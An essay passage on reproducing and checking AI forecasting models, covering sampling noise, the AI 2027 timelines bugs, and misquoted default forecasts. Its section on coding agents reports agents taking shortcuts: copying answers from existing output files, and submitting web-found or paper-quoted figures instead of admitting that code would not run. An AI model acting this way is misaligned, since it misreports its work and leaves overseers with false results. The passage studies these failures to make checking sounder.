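If two people each run this model 1,000 times and get medians three months apart, the random draws are enough to explain the gap. With 100 runs each, even a one-year gap is little evidence that anything else differed. A modeller who wants to quote a median to the nearest month needs at least 10,000 runs.

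Late percentiles are much noisier, because few runs fall near them. The standard error of the 90th percentile in this example is about 15 / √*n* years, nearly four times that of the median. Two estimates of the 90th percentile, each from 1,000 runs, could differ by 16 months by chance. More runs would narrow that gap, but not the range from 1.4 to 11.2 years, which comes from the modeller's uncertainty about the parameters.

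Two median takeoff times have been published for the Full Takeoff Model, 2.9 years in Davidson's report and 3.6 on the model's website. The report's 10th and 90th percentiles correspond to a log standard deviation of about 1.1, so with 10,000 runs the standard error of the median is about two weeks. The two medians are more than eight months apart, so chance can't explain the difference, and the code, the inputs or the sampling method must have changed.

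A modeller can also cancel most of the noise by using the same random draws before and after a change. Suppose a new assumption makes every arrival time 5% shorter, so the median falls from 4 years to 3.8, or by 2.4 months. With fresh draws and 1,000 runs, noise would hide that shift. With the same draws, the arrival time in each run falls by exactly 5%, and so does the median. A playground that compares distributions before and after a slider moves should therefore keep its seed fixed.

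### Spreadsheets that redraw and websites that move on

Spreadsheets make it hard to hold the draws fixed. The usual function for random numbers, RAND, produces new ones whenever the sheet recalculates, normally after any edit. In a spreadsheet with 100 simulated rows and the distribution above, the median date would typically move by about seven months each time, even if the user had only corrected an unrelated number. A user who changes the growth rate and sees the date move by six months can't tell how much of the shift came from that change.

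The author can avoid this by pasting the random draws into the sheet as fixed numbers, which the formulas then convert into parameters. The author can also replace the random draws with evenly spaced percentiles of each distribution, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of uncertain parameters.

A model hosted on a website may change after its results are published. Someone who reads the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post and opens the model's site today will find the version that Lifland and colleagues revised in August 2026. If Lifland's settings no longer give late 2030 for the Automated Coder, the reader hasn't found an error in the post. Reproducing the published figure requires the same code, so the modeller has to keep the old version available and the reader has to know which version the figure came from.

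### AI agents that rerun code

AI agents, which can run commands and respond to errors by themselves, can now do much of the repair work. *CORE-Bench* (2024), a test by Siegel and colleagues, contains 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. In each task, the agent must run a paper's code and answer questions about the results. At the hardest level, it gets the code, the data and the author's readme file, but no separate instructions for running the code.

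Scores on the test have risen quickly. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score at the hardest level was 19% when the test came out and 51% in a later comparison. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the best agent had solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version, and five other set-ups had solved 38.

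Nadgir and colleagues made the corrections after reading records of what the agents had done. They found 15 errors in the 45 original tasks, including wrong answer keys, and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts. In some of these, an agent could skip the reproduction and copy the answer from an output file already in the package.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to the computer and manages its work. GPT-5 scored 26.7% on the original tasks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) with the test developers' scaffold, and 84.6% on the corrected tasks with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The corrections may explain part of the gap, but GPT-5.4 also scored much higher with Codex when both runs used the corrected tasks (94.9%, compared with 51.3% on the developers' scaffold).

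Nadgir and colleagues also classified all 56 failures in ten sets of runs, which made 390 attempts in total.

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong quantity or calculation | 18 |
| Ran out of time repeating failed fixes | 14 |
| Gave up without an answer | 7 |
| Could not install required software | 6 |
| Fell back on reading an image or searching the web | 5 |
| Ran out of time because the program was slow | 3 |
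| Rounding | 2 |
| Wrong answer format | 1 |

For someone checking a forecast, the 18 wrong quantities and the five fallbacks are more worrying than the failures that produced no answer, because the first two produce a number that looks like a success. In one case, the links to the data were broken, and instead of repairing them, the agent searched the web for the paper's reported results and submitted a figure from a different experiment.

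The agents' confidence did not help identify such cases. In repeated runs with Codex, they succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. How an agent dealt with an error was more informative. Agents succeeded in 95% of attempts where they fixed the specific fault, compared with 68% where they rewrote the program from scratch. A rewritten program is also no longer the published code, so getting the same numbers from it would be a form of replication. Anyone who uses an agent should ask for a list of every line it changed.

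Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small trial with people. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, using an agent in 25 sessions and working without one in another 25. The sessions without an agent took about 2.1 times as long, and five of them reached the three-hour limit. In 19 of the sessions with an agent, the agent did the whole job alone. The trial measured speed, but it had no independent answers to check the results against.

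These scores can't be compared with the 4% and 24% for notebooks, because *CORE-Bench* took its original tasks only from code already confirmed to run. Alizadeh and colleagues made a similar selection for their test, which covers 221 tasks from 54 social science papers. Apart from ten tasks that missing data or code made impossible, they kept only results that came out identical in three manual runs.

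| Agent | Tasks correct | Papers with every task correct | Tasks with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 93.4% | 78.0% | 0% |
| Codex | 62.1% | 35.8% | 17.8% |

Codex often failed because of missing R packages, file paths from the original author's computer and incompatible versions, the same faults that stopped the automatic tests. The same model and scaffold scored 97.4% on the corrected *CORE-Bench* tasks. Those tasks came from one website with a standard format, while Alizadeh and colleagues took theirs from five archives and blocked web searches. An agent's score on one collection is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on a modeller's untidy repository.

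The most useful result for forecasting is that giving the agents the paper's PDF made both slightly better overall but worse on the ten impossible tasks. Claude Code's rate of recognising these tasks as impossible fell from 100% to 63%, and Codex's fell from 100% to 90%. Alizadeh and colleagues observe that the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the code could not run. Well-known forecasts present a similar risk even without a PDF, because a model may have learned the headline date in training. A careful checker would withhold the published result and also change an input to see whether the agent's answer changes as the formulas imply.

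### Checking a forecasting model

Neither 4% nor 24% is a good estimate of the chance that a forecasting model still works, because its authors usually expect strangers to use it, unlike a student who uploads homework. Some outsiders have succeeded in using these models. Hobbhahn published a modified copy of Cotra's notebook two years after her report, and Crox put new growth rates into Davidson's model. But both wanted a new forecast. Checking the old one requires first running the model with every input unchanged to see whether it produces the published figure.

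To reproduce the Full Takeoff Model's results, someone would have to work out which version of the code Davidson used for his report, because there are no numbered releases. They would also have to find the spreadsheet values from the same time and settle which of the two published descriptions of the sampling is right. After 10,000 runs, their median takeoff should be within about six weeks of 2.9 years. A median of 3.6 years would match the website's description instead, and would suggest that they had the wrong version.

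## What errors have outsiders found once code and data were public?

Code that runs and reproduces the published figures can still contain mistakes. The best-documented example in AI forecasting is the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with a long write-up and about 300 lines of code. The project had offered bounties for criticism, and according to its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, it paid $500 each to two outsiders. They were Peter Johnson, who raised his objections in a forum, and titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who wrote *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Their criticisms included both clear errors in the model and disagreements about the future that debugging could not settle.

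### How the model extended the trend

The model has two methods for forecasting when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. The simpler one extends METR's trend in time horizons. Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation has four steps.

1. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and draws the time until the horizon first doubles, with a median of 4.5 months.
2. It draws the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland's central value was 10 years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic's was 1.5 months.
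3. It adds up the doublings in between, plus a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough.
4. It shortens the total, because AI will already be speeding up research along the way.

Growth is *superexponential* in 40–45% of runs, which in this program means that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A similar share of runs has a constant doubling time, and in the rest each doubling takes longer than the last.

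The authors preferred their second method, which starts from the point when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering. It extends the time horizon from there, then adds separate estimates for the gaps between the test and real work at an AI company.

### Infinity after 45 months

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, *n* doublings take

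4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n* − 1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months.

However large *n* becomes, the total stays below 45 months. So the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, which is the first doubling time divided by the 10% reduction. The program uses this sum to get the time from the number of doublings. titotal rearranged it to get the horizon *H* after *t* months:

*H* = 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58).

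The 15 minutes only multiplies the result, so changing it can't change the month in which the bracketed term reaches zero. After that month the formula gives complex numbers, as titotal found for the horizon in 2030.

The table shows the time until AI can do a task that takes a person a month (about 167 working hours). The times exclude the speed-up from AI-assisted research, which would shorten all four.

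| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45.2 | 203 months | 45 months |

An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds could do essentially nothing. Starting there adds more than 13 years if the doubling time is constant, but about 16 months in the superexponential variant, because by the 45th doubling the horizon doubles in a little over a day.

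The Reddit user mambo-12345 exposed the problem by running the simulation with an input of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal says this run prompted a closer look at the formula.

Johnson raised the same objection with the authors. The 80% range for the first doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, so in most superexponential runs the horizon becomes infinite between 25 and 90 months from the start. He argued that because these runs make up 40–45% of the total, they nearly determine the median by themselves. Lifland first replied that the medians in Johnson's graph ranged from 2027 to 2035, which looked to him like a real response to the starting horizon. He attributed the similar peaks to a slowdown he expected around 2029, when investment and the number of researchers could no longer grow as fast.

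Johnson then plotted only the superexponential runs, with starting horizons from 15 milliseconds to four hours, and the dates hardly changed. Lifland changed his mind about very low starting values. He explained that the authors had in effect tied the rate of acceleration to the horizon AI had at the time, so the rate no longer made sense for a very different horizon.

Lifland's first reply was right about the model as a whole, since a shift in the median to 2035 is large. But the early dates made *AI 2027* famous, and they came disproportionately from the runs that ignored the starting horizon. Johnson thought such an influential assumption should appear at the front of the write-up, along with tests of how the results changed without it. Lifland agreed that it deserved more prominence, but thought more testing would have taken much longer and led to similar conclusions.

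### What should happen to the other parameters?

The authors later gave a fuller answer. They argue that if growth is superexponential, the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is. Someone who enters a lower starting horizon should therefore also enter a longer first doubling time, so that the horizon is doubling every 4.5 months by the time it reaches 15 minutes.

An AI with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds needs about 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the doubling from 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, the first must take about 16 years and the horizon becomes infinite after about 163 years. The published program gives 45 months because it sets the first doubling at 4.5 months even when the horizon starts at 15 nanoseconds.

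I think this answer is coherent, but it means that two inputs that look independent are linked, and a user had no way of knowing this. The link also matters for ordinary updates. Suppose that 4.5 months later AI has a horizon of 30 minutes, exactly as the model predicted. A user who enters the new horizon but leaves the doubling time at 4.5 months gets an infinite horizon 45 months from the new date, although only 40.5 months remained on the original curve. The predicted date becomes 4.5 months later even though the model was right so far. To keep the original date, the user would also have had to shorten the doubling time to about four months.

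### The research speed-up bug

The clearest bug was in the last of the four steps. The program multiplies the pace of research by a factor for help from AI. The factor's median was about 1.1 at the start and, in Lifland's forecast, 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. The program had to fill in the values between.

titotal checked this part by running it backwards, a test called a *backcast*. For 2022 it gave an overall pace of about 0.6, where 1 is the pace without any help. This would mean that AI tools were slowing research down in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that such tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

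titotal concluded that the authors had chosen an unjustified equation. Lifland looked at the same backcast and recognised a programming mistake. He had meant the *excess* over 1 to grow by equal proportions, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the program applied equal proportions to the whole factor.

| Share of the way to a superhuman coder | Factor in the program | Factor Lifland intended |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
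| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The two columns agree at both ends, so checking only the inputs would not have revealed the problem. In between, the program made AI far too helpful too early. The intended version also can't fall below 1 when run backwards.

An outsider could see that the backcast was implausible but could not tell whether a bug or a bad assumption was the cause. Lifland acknowledges that the write-up did not specify the interpolation. The best evidence of his intent was that the program's settings stored each factor with 1 already subtracted. That would be a strange choice for someone who wanted to interpolate the whole factor.

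Fixing this bug alone delayed the model's median arrival date for a superhuman coder by nine months. The AI Futures Project found that, after the fix, the superexponential curve matched METR's earlier measurements much better, while the curve with a constant doubling time matched them worse. It attributes the better match to luck, because it had not run the model backwards before publishing it.

### Where the write-up, the program and the graph disagreed

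The write-up for the second method describes fitting an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores to estimate when AI will match the best human. titotal searched the program for this calculation and didn't find it. Each forecaster had typed in a range of dates instead.

| Source of the date | 80% range for matching the best human on RE-Bench |
|---|---|
| Curve fitted to the scores | early 2026 to early 2027 |
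| Jurkovic's input | August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Lifland's input | September 2025 to January 2031 |

titotal at first also accused the authors of leaving these inputs out of the write-up, then found them in a table there and apologised. The authors replied that the fitted curve had informed their estimates, and that the write-up gave a reason for adjusting it. They accepted that this wasn't clear enough and added a sentence. Since the two forecasters' inputs differed, a careful reader could have worked out that neither came straight from the fit. But the name of the method, "benchmarks and gaps", gives the benchmark data a larger role than they had.

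The fitted curve was S-shaped, and the authors guessed that it would level off at a score of 2.0, above the best human's 1.5. They reported that moving this ceiling made little difference, but titotal pointed out that they had tested only values above 1.5, and that with a ceiling of 1.4 AI would never match the best human. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the curve was already close to it. The top of an S-shaped curve is hard to estimate from data on the lower part, so the authors had to use their judgment to set the ceiling, however they calculated the rest.

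titotal also found steps in the second method that contradicted each other. The authors assumed that the doubling time would have fallen to about three months by the time AI matched the best human, partly because growth might be superexponential. The program then used this shorter time even in runs whose doubling time was supposed to be constant. A later step assumed three months again, after about eight more doublings, when the superexponential rule would have reduced it to 1.3. The authors accepted the first point as a poor compromise and granted that the second might be right. They dropped the RE-Bench part from their next model.

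The most widely seen mismatch was in a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which showed a curve of rising time horizons next to METR's measurements. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%, and no part of the code produced the curve. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve was only "meant to give a rough sense" of the model. By then, members of the team had shared versions of the graph and cited new AI systems that landed near the curve as support for their forecast.

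A patient reader could have found a problem without the code. According to titotal's reading of the curve, the horizon took about a year and a half to double from 8 to 16 seconds and about a year to double again, which is a third less time instead of the intended 15%. Months later the authors traced this to a mistake in the graph's formula, which applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's *logarithm* instead of doublings of the horizon.

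The authors apologised but think titotal exaggerated the harm. Their model's central path had lower horizons in 2025 than the graph showed, so the new results would have looked like stronger evidence for early dates if compared with the real model. The authors seem right about the direction, but testing a curve that the model didn't produce can't confirm the model, and readers had no way of knowing that the curve wasn't the model's.

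A smaller detail in the code also worried titotal. The program seemed to take its starting date from the computer's clock, so the same settings might give a later answer when run on a later day. Anyone trying to reproduce the published figures would first have to set a fixed starting date.

### A fixed number that should have had a range

Most parameters in the model had a probability distribution, but two important ones were fixed. The starting horizon was always 15 minutes, and each doubling time was always 10% shorter than the one before.

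The first omission matters little. If the true starting horizon was half as long, AI needs one more doubling to reach a month-long horizon. That adds 4.5 months in a run with a constant doubling time and less than two months in a superexponential run. The second omission matters more, and its effect depends on the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

| Reduction in each doubling time | Month-long horizon | Ten-year horizon | Infinite horizon |
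|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34 months | 51 months | 90 months |
| 10% | 28 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 23 months | 28 months | 30 months |

Lifland recalled that he had tried adding uncertainty to this rate before publication and it hadn't seemed to change much, though he might have been mistaken. The table suggests how he and titotal could both have had a point. Tripling the reduction from 5% to 15% moves the date by 11 months with a requirement near Jurkovic's, but by almost two years with Lifland's own requirement of ten years.

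The settings Johnson posted also include a range for the superexponential speed-up, with a comment marking it as unused. Lifland gave the rate a distribution in a revised model, which appeared on the website in June 2025.

### The argument over superexponential growth

The authors kept the assumption behind most of these findings. They now think they should have given superexponential growth more than 45% weight.

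Their main argument is that steady doubling of the time horizon never leads to AI that can handle tasks of any length, because such an AI would have an infinite time horizon. The same argument is behind the growth factor in the AI Futures Model, and METR's original paper on time horizons also made it.

titotal objected that even a horizon of a thousand years would imply an extraordinarily powerful AI, and that an infinite one makes no sense if it means a task requiring infinite human time. Part of this dispute is about definitions. The authors measure a task by how long it takes people, so an AI needs only to keep beating people as tasks get longer. They do accept a real possibility that its success rate would eventually fall below 80% on extremely long tasks, which would make the horizon finite.

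Their second argument is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, while going from thousand-year to two-thousand-year tasks mostly takes planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. These last three skills carry over from one long task to another, so an AI that has them should find each further doubling easier. titotal expects the opposite for language models, because they have far more examples and tutorials to learn from for short tasks than for long ones.

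Neither of the authors' arguments implies that the reduction should be 10% or that it should begin at 15 minutes. Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how hard various jumps in horizon would be before calculating what his answers implied. Comparing jumps of a few hours with jumps of a few weeks gave a reduction of about 7% per doubling, and comparing weeks with years gave about 30%. His estimates therefore implied a curve that bends later and more sharply than the one in the program. He kept the simple curve for the next model, with a median reduction of 8%, because he found no equally simple alternative that fit his views better.

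The matter can't be settled from the measurements either. titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted very well. One becomes infinite by 2030, when the other has reached a horizon of only a few months. The authors liked this demonstration and agreed that the recent data were weak evidence for superexponential growth.

But they had cited the faster recent trend to support it, and Johnson thought they were counting the trend twice. The program already included a second source of acceleration, AI's help with research, which could explain the same data. Lifland considered the two effects separate and wanted to include both. They are separate mechanisms, but a forecaster who uses one observation to justify both will overestimate their combined effect.

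titotal's critique contains an argument about release dates that needed no code at all. The write-up claimed that companies had begun to release AI systems sooner after training them, and that allowing for this would make the trend look more superexponential. Suppose that a company releases two systems 24 months apart, the first seven months after training and the second one month after. It finished training them 30 months apart, so underlying progress was slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

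Critics and the authors also disagreed about how complicated such a model should be. titotal counted at least nine parameters in the simpler method and thought 11 data points could not support them. METR's Thomas Kwa later raised a similar concern about the successor model, since complex models can be more accurate but are also more prone to overfitting, or matching noise in past data. The authors answer that they would otherwise adjust the output by intuition, and that putting the same judgments into the model makes them visible. This is a good defence of including a mechanism if the write-up explains it, but the authors concede that theirs often didn't.

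### How much did the corrections change?

With Lifland's parameters, the simpler method originally gave August 2027 as the median for a superhuman coder. After the authors addressed the bugs and possible improvements that titotal and Johnson had pointed out, along with a few minor ones they found themselves, the median moved to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

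The research speed-up bug, the most clear-cut mistake, accounts for nine of these 27 months when the authors fix only that. The rest of the shift came from other changes.

The AI Futures Project says revisions of this size are normal in a young field and stresses that 30% is still a substantial chance. A reader who relied on the first figure might reasonably care more that it almost halved. But neither figure was the authors' all-things-considered forecast, and Lifland's own median was already 2030.

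Corrected code shows what the authors' assumptions imply, but those assumptions may still be wrong. If the group's November 2026 forecast for 2027 proves right, the faulty program's median will have been more accurate than the corrected one.

### From 2040 to 2030 in the Full Takeoff Model

Daniel Kokotajlo gave another example in the reply to titotal to show that large corrections are common. He wrote that Davidson's Full Takeoff Model had been far off on some key parameters, and that fixing the error moved its median from about 2040 to about 2030.

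The claim probably comes from *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which gives the same two dates and seems to be the revision that Scott Alexander credits to John Crox. It changes two inputs and runs the model with each change.

| Settings | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| Effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold | late 2034 |
| Training requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶ | 2032 |
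| Both changes | late 2028 |

The first change uses Epoch AI's later measurements of yearly growth in training compute (four- to fivefold) and algorithmic efficiency (about threefold). The playground's setting is the growth rate of research *inputs*, so the update calculates that rate from the growth in efficiency. With Davidson's return to software research of 1.25, inputs must grow 2.4-fold a year, because 2.4^1.25 is about 3.

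The second change depends much more on judgment. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* cites tests and surveys as suggesting that current AI systems could already automate roughly 1–10% of research tasks in AI. The update uses a central value of 2.5%, estimates that those systems used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, and applies Davidson's assumptions about how much more compute full automation needs. It describes this change as more debatable than the first and says the true share could lie outside the 1–10% range.

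With both changes, the Full Takeoff Model gave late 2028. The author then moved to separate spreadsheets, so that growth in computing power and algorithms would slow as costs rose, and built three scenarios with full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. The update's mean of 2030 comes from these scenarios rather than directly from the model, and is apparently their average. The spreadsheets also leave out most of the feedback from AI to research that had made Davidson's model distinctive.

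So "fixing the error" covers one input that later data contradicted and another that people still disagree about. Nobody had found a fault in the code. Readers could also dispute both inputs as soon as they saw the values. In a comment under *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, one reader complained that Davidson's training requirement was far too high. The reader reported that Kokotajlo used 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and guessed that most AI safety researchers would choose something near 10³¹. The playground added a quick way to see how many years each disagreement shifted the forecast.

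### When the data behind a forecast are wrong

A forecasting model can also inherit errors from the measurements it uses. In March 2026 METR corrected its time horizon estimates, which lowered the figures for recent AI systems by up to 20%. Every model that uses the old figures as inputs needs to be updated.

The direct effect on a forecast is small. Shortening a horizon by 20% sets it back by about a third of a doubling. In the original *AI 2027* model, this would delay a month-long horizon by about six weeks with a constant doubling time, and by less than three weeks in the superexponential variant. Indirectly, lowering only the recent figures also makes the measured trend less steep. If the horizon seemed to double six times over some period but the last figure was 20% too high, it actually doubled about 5.7 times, and each doubling took about 6% longer.

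Another correction concerned a scaling law. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated how a language model's error falls as its size and its training data grow. Developers use this result, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, to decide how to divide a computing budget between the two, and forecasters have used it to estimate training requirements. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it in three ways. The third fits this formula to the results of their training runs:

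error = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*,

where *N* is the size of the network, *D* is the amount of training data and the other five letters are numbers to estimate.

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues tried to repeat this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024). DeepMind had not released the data, so they recovered about 240 data points from a figure in DeepMind's paper, using the position and colour of each dot in the image file. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also called for much more training data for a given network than the other two methods did. Its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind probably carried out fewer than 500.

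The original team investigated and confirmed the problem. The program that searched for the best fit had stopped too early because the team had incorrectly scaled the quantity it was minimising. With the corrected fit, the third method roughly agreed with the other two, so the paper's main advice still held. The suspicious margins of error were visible in the paper, but showing that the formula was wrong required data, which outsiders might not have been able to recover if DeepMind had drawn the figure less precisely.

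### Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet

In the most famous case, from economics, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in 2010 that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average. Politicians cited the paper to argue for cutting public spending. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, could not reproduce the result from public data, so he asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their spreadsheet, and they sent it.

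Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin showed in 2013 that a spreadsheet formula had left five countries out of the average. People still associate the case with this mistake, although it changed the result by only 0.3 percentage points. With all their changes, the three economists got average growth of 2.2%. Most of the difference came from years that Reinhart and Rogoff had excluded and how they weighted countries. They gave each country equal weight, however many years of high debt it had, so one bad year in New Zealand (−7.6%) counted as much as 19 years in Britain.

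Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the spreadsheet error but defended the weighting. As in *AI 2027*, the indisputable mistake caused the smaller part of the change. Herndon and his co-authors still needed the spreadsheet to measure how much each choice contributed.

### What critics needed to find each problem

| Finding | What was enough to find it |
|---|---|
| The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months | One sentence of the write-up and some algebra |
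| The starting horizon hardly affects the earliest dates | Code that runs with new inputs |
| The research speed-up is wrong | The code, and an author who knew the intended formula |
| The program doesn't contain the RE-Bench fit | The write-up and the code together |
| The graph doesn't follow its caption | The graph |
| The graph doesn't come from the model | The code, or an answer from the authors |
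| The argument about release dates points the wrong way | The write-up |
| The Full Takeoff Model's inputs are out of date | The list of inputs and newer measurements |
| The Chinchilla formula doesn't fit its data | The data, here recovered from a figure |
| Reinhart and Rogoff's average omits five countries | The spreadsheet |

Readers could have found several of the most serious problems, including the infinite horizon, from the text alone, but running the code showed how much they mattered. Until the Reddit user and Johnson changed the starting horizon, the authors could reasonably have believed that the strange behaviour occurred only far outside the range their forecast depended on.

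The research speed-up bug would probably have stayed hidden without the code, since the write-up didn't include the interpolation formula and the inputs at both ends looked sensible. titotal had all 300 lines of code but noticed the bug by running the model back to 2022 and comparing the result with what the authors believed about that year.

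## Do default settings become the answer that people quote?

A reader can get a forecast date from an interactive model without changing any settings, because the modellers have usually filled in every value. The best-documented case of a default forecast being attributed to the wrong person followed the launch of the AI Futures Model. Until January 2026, its website opened on a forecast made with Eli Lifland's median parameters. According to the AI Futures Project, four newspapers implied that this was the view of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, although the project had labelled the parameters as Lifland's at the top left of the page. The project then changed the default to Kokotajlo's parameters.

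### From one author's settings to another's forecast

The project names articles in the Guardian, the Washington Post, the Daily Mirror and the Independent (*AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*). The complaint is only partly true of the Independent article, which attributes the date to the group's "new modelling", with "2034 its revised prediction for the development of superintelligence", and separately reports Kokotajlo's own answer as "around 2030". But the article names no other member of the group and doesn't explain why the two dates differ, so a hurried reader could easily take both as his. It also presents the quoted words as Kokotajlo's explanation of the new model, though he wrote them in November 2025, a month before the model came out.

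The same article describes a delay of about three years, which would move 2027 to 2030 rather than 2034. That figure may come from the modellers' launch post, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which reports a shift of roughly three to five years in the date for full coding automation, but 2034 was a date for superintelligence.

An article in the business magazine Inc, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), is blunter: "Now, Kokotajlo forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034". The project criticises Inc for implying that the authors had been confident about 2027, but oddly leaves it off the list of publications that mixed up the two forecasters, so the true number of such publications may be five or more.

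Some coverage gave the dates without saying whose settings had produced them. In Japan, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* by 一色 (Isshiki) reported May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. He called these representative values from a probabilistic model and warned that neither event was certain to happen in the month given. He attributed the delay mainly to power shortages, slow data centre construction and limits on chip supply, whereas the modellers attributed it mostly to improvements in how they model AI's help with research. Journalists may supply plausible reasons of their own when a web page shows a date without explaining it.

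The confusion continued after the group published its correction. Almost nine months later, on 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that in January Kokotajlo had moved his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2027 to 2034. His actual median in January was December 2030. The 2034 date was for superintelligence and was based on Lifland's settings. The story was also out of date, because Kokotajlo had since moved his forecasts to earlier dates, in April and again in August.

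### A mode, a median and a single run

The newspapers also compared different statistics. The *mode* is the single most likely year, and the *median* is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explaining that 2027 was their mode when they published the scenario and that their medians were somewhat later. According to the AI Futures Project, the four newspapers compared this old mode with the new model's median-parameter run.

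| Date | Milestone | What the date is |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AGI | Mode of the *AI 2027* authors, April 2025 |
| 2028 | AGI | Kokotajlo's median, April 2025 |
| December 2030 | AGI | Kokotajlo's median, January 2026 |
| July 2034 | Superintelligence | One run with Lifland's median parameters |
| January 2035 | AGI | Lifland's median, January 2026 |

Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, less than the seven-year delay someone would find by comparing 2027 with 2034. The project concedes that the comparison was tricky to get right, because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

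These statistics can be far apart even when nobody disagrees. Suppose a forecaster expects two phases, one up to the automation of coding and another from there to superintelligence. The phases are independent, and the length of each has a lognormal distribution with a median of 2 years and a log standard deviation of 1.

| Summary of the total time | Result |
|---|---|
| Mode | about 2.8 years |
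| Run with both phases at their medians | 4.0 years |
| Median of the simulated totals | about 4.9 years |
| Mean of the simulated totals | about 6.6 years |

The spread arises because delays can be much larger than savings. Each phase is as likely to take more than 4 years as less than 1, but taking 4 years adds two years to the total, while taking 1 year saves only one. The mean of a phase is 2 × e^(1/2), or about 3.3 years, and the mean of the total is twice that, though medians don't add up in this way.

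If a website opened on the 4-year run, visitors would see a faster path than most of those the model generates, since only about 39% of the simulated totals are 4 years or less. If the forecaster published the mode one year and the simulated median the next, a reporter could announce a two-year delay even though the forecast had not changed.

In the real model, the default run was later than the simulated median for automated coding and earlier for superintelligence. Isshiki's dates are probably those of the default run, since the newspapers' 2034 date matches and the website was still showing Lifland's settings at about that time. His date for automated coding, May 2031, is about half a year later than the median of the simulations with Lifland's parameters, which was late 2030. The run's date for superintelligence, July 2034, was at least two years earlier than the simulated median. With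 the same parameters, the median for TED-AI, the milestone for matching top human experts, was about the middle of 2036, and the median for superintelligence can't be earlier than that because it is a harder milestone.

July 2034 wasn't Lifland's all-things-considered forecast either, because his median for TED-AI alone was January 2035. So the most widely quoted number from the launch was neither man's median forecast. Changing the default to Kokotajlo's parameters corrects the name that people attach to the date, but the date can still differ from his median because it comes from a single run.

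Sometimes the gap is small enough to ignore. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues extrapolated AI's research taste to forecast when AI could replace all human AI researchers. They got July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the parameters. A forecast of less than a year leaves little room for long delays, so the two figures are less likely to be this close in a forecast for the 2030s.

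### Other defaults that became a model's prediction

Experts quote defaults too. In its comparison of earlier models, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives one date for each: 2050 for Cotra's report, 2040 for Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and 2034 for GATE. It mentions that the settings were Davidson's and GATE's own, whereas the newspapers didn't mention that the settings they quoted were Lifland's. But it lists Cotra's median beside the result of a median-parameter run as if they were the same kind of number. It also gives only one date for Cotra's three presets, whose medians were up to fifty years apart.

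Epoch AI had asked people not to read GATE's results as forecasts, and its documentation describes the numbers as much less reliable than the general patterns. The AI Futures modellers cited GATE's date anyway, presumably because they needed one for each model they compared.

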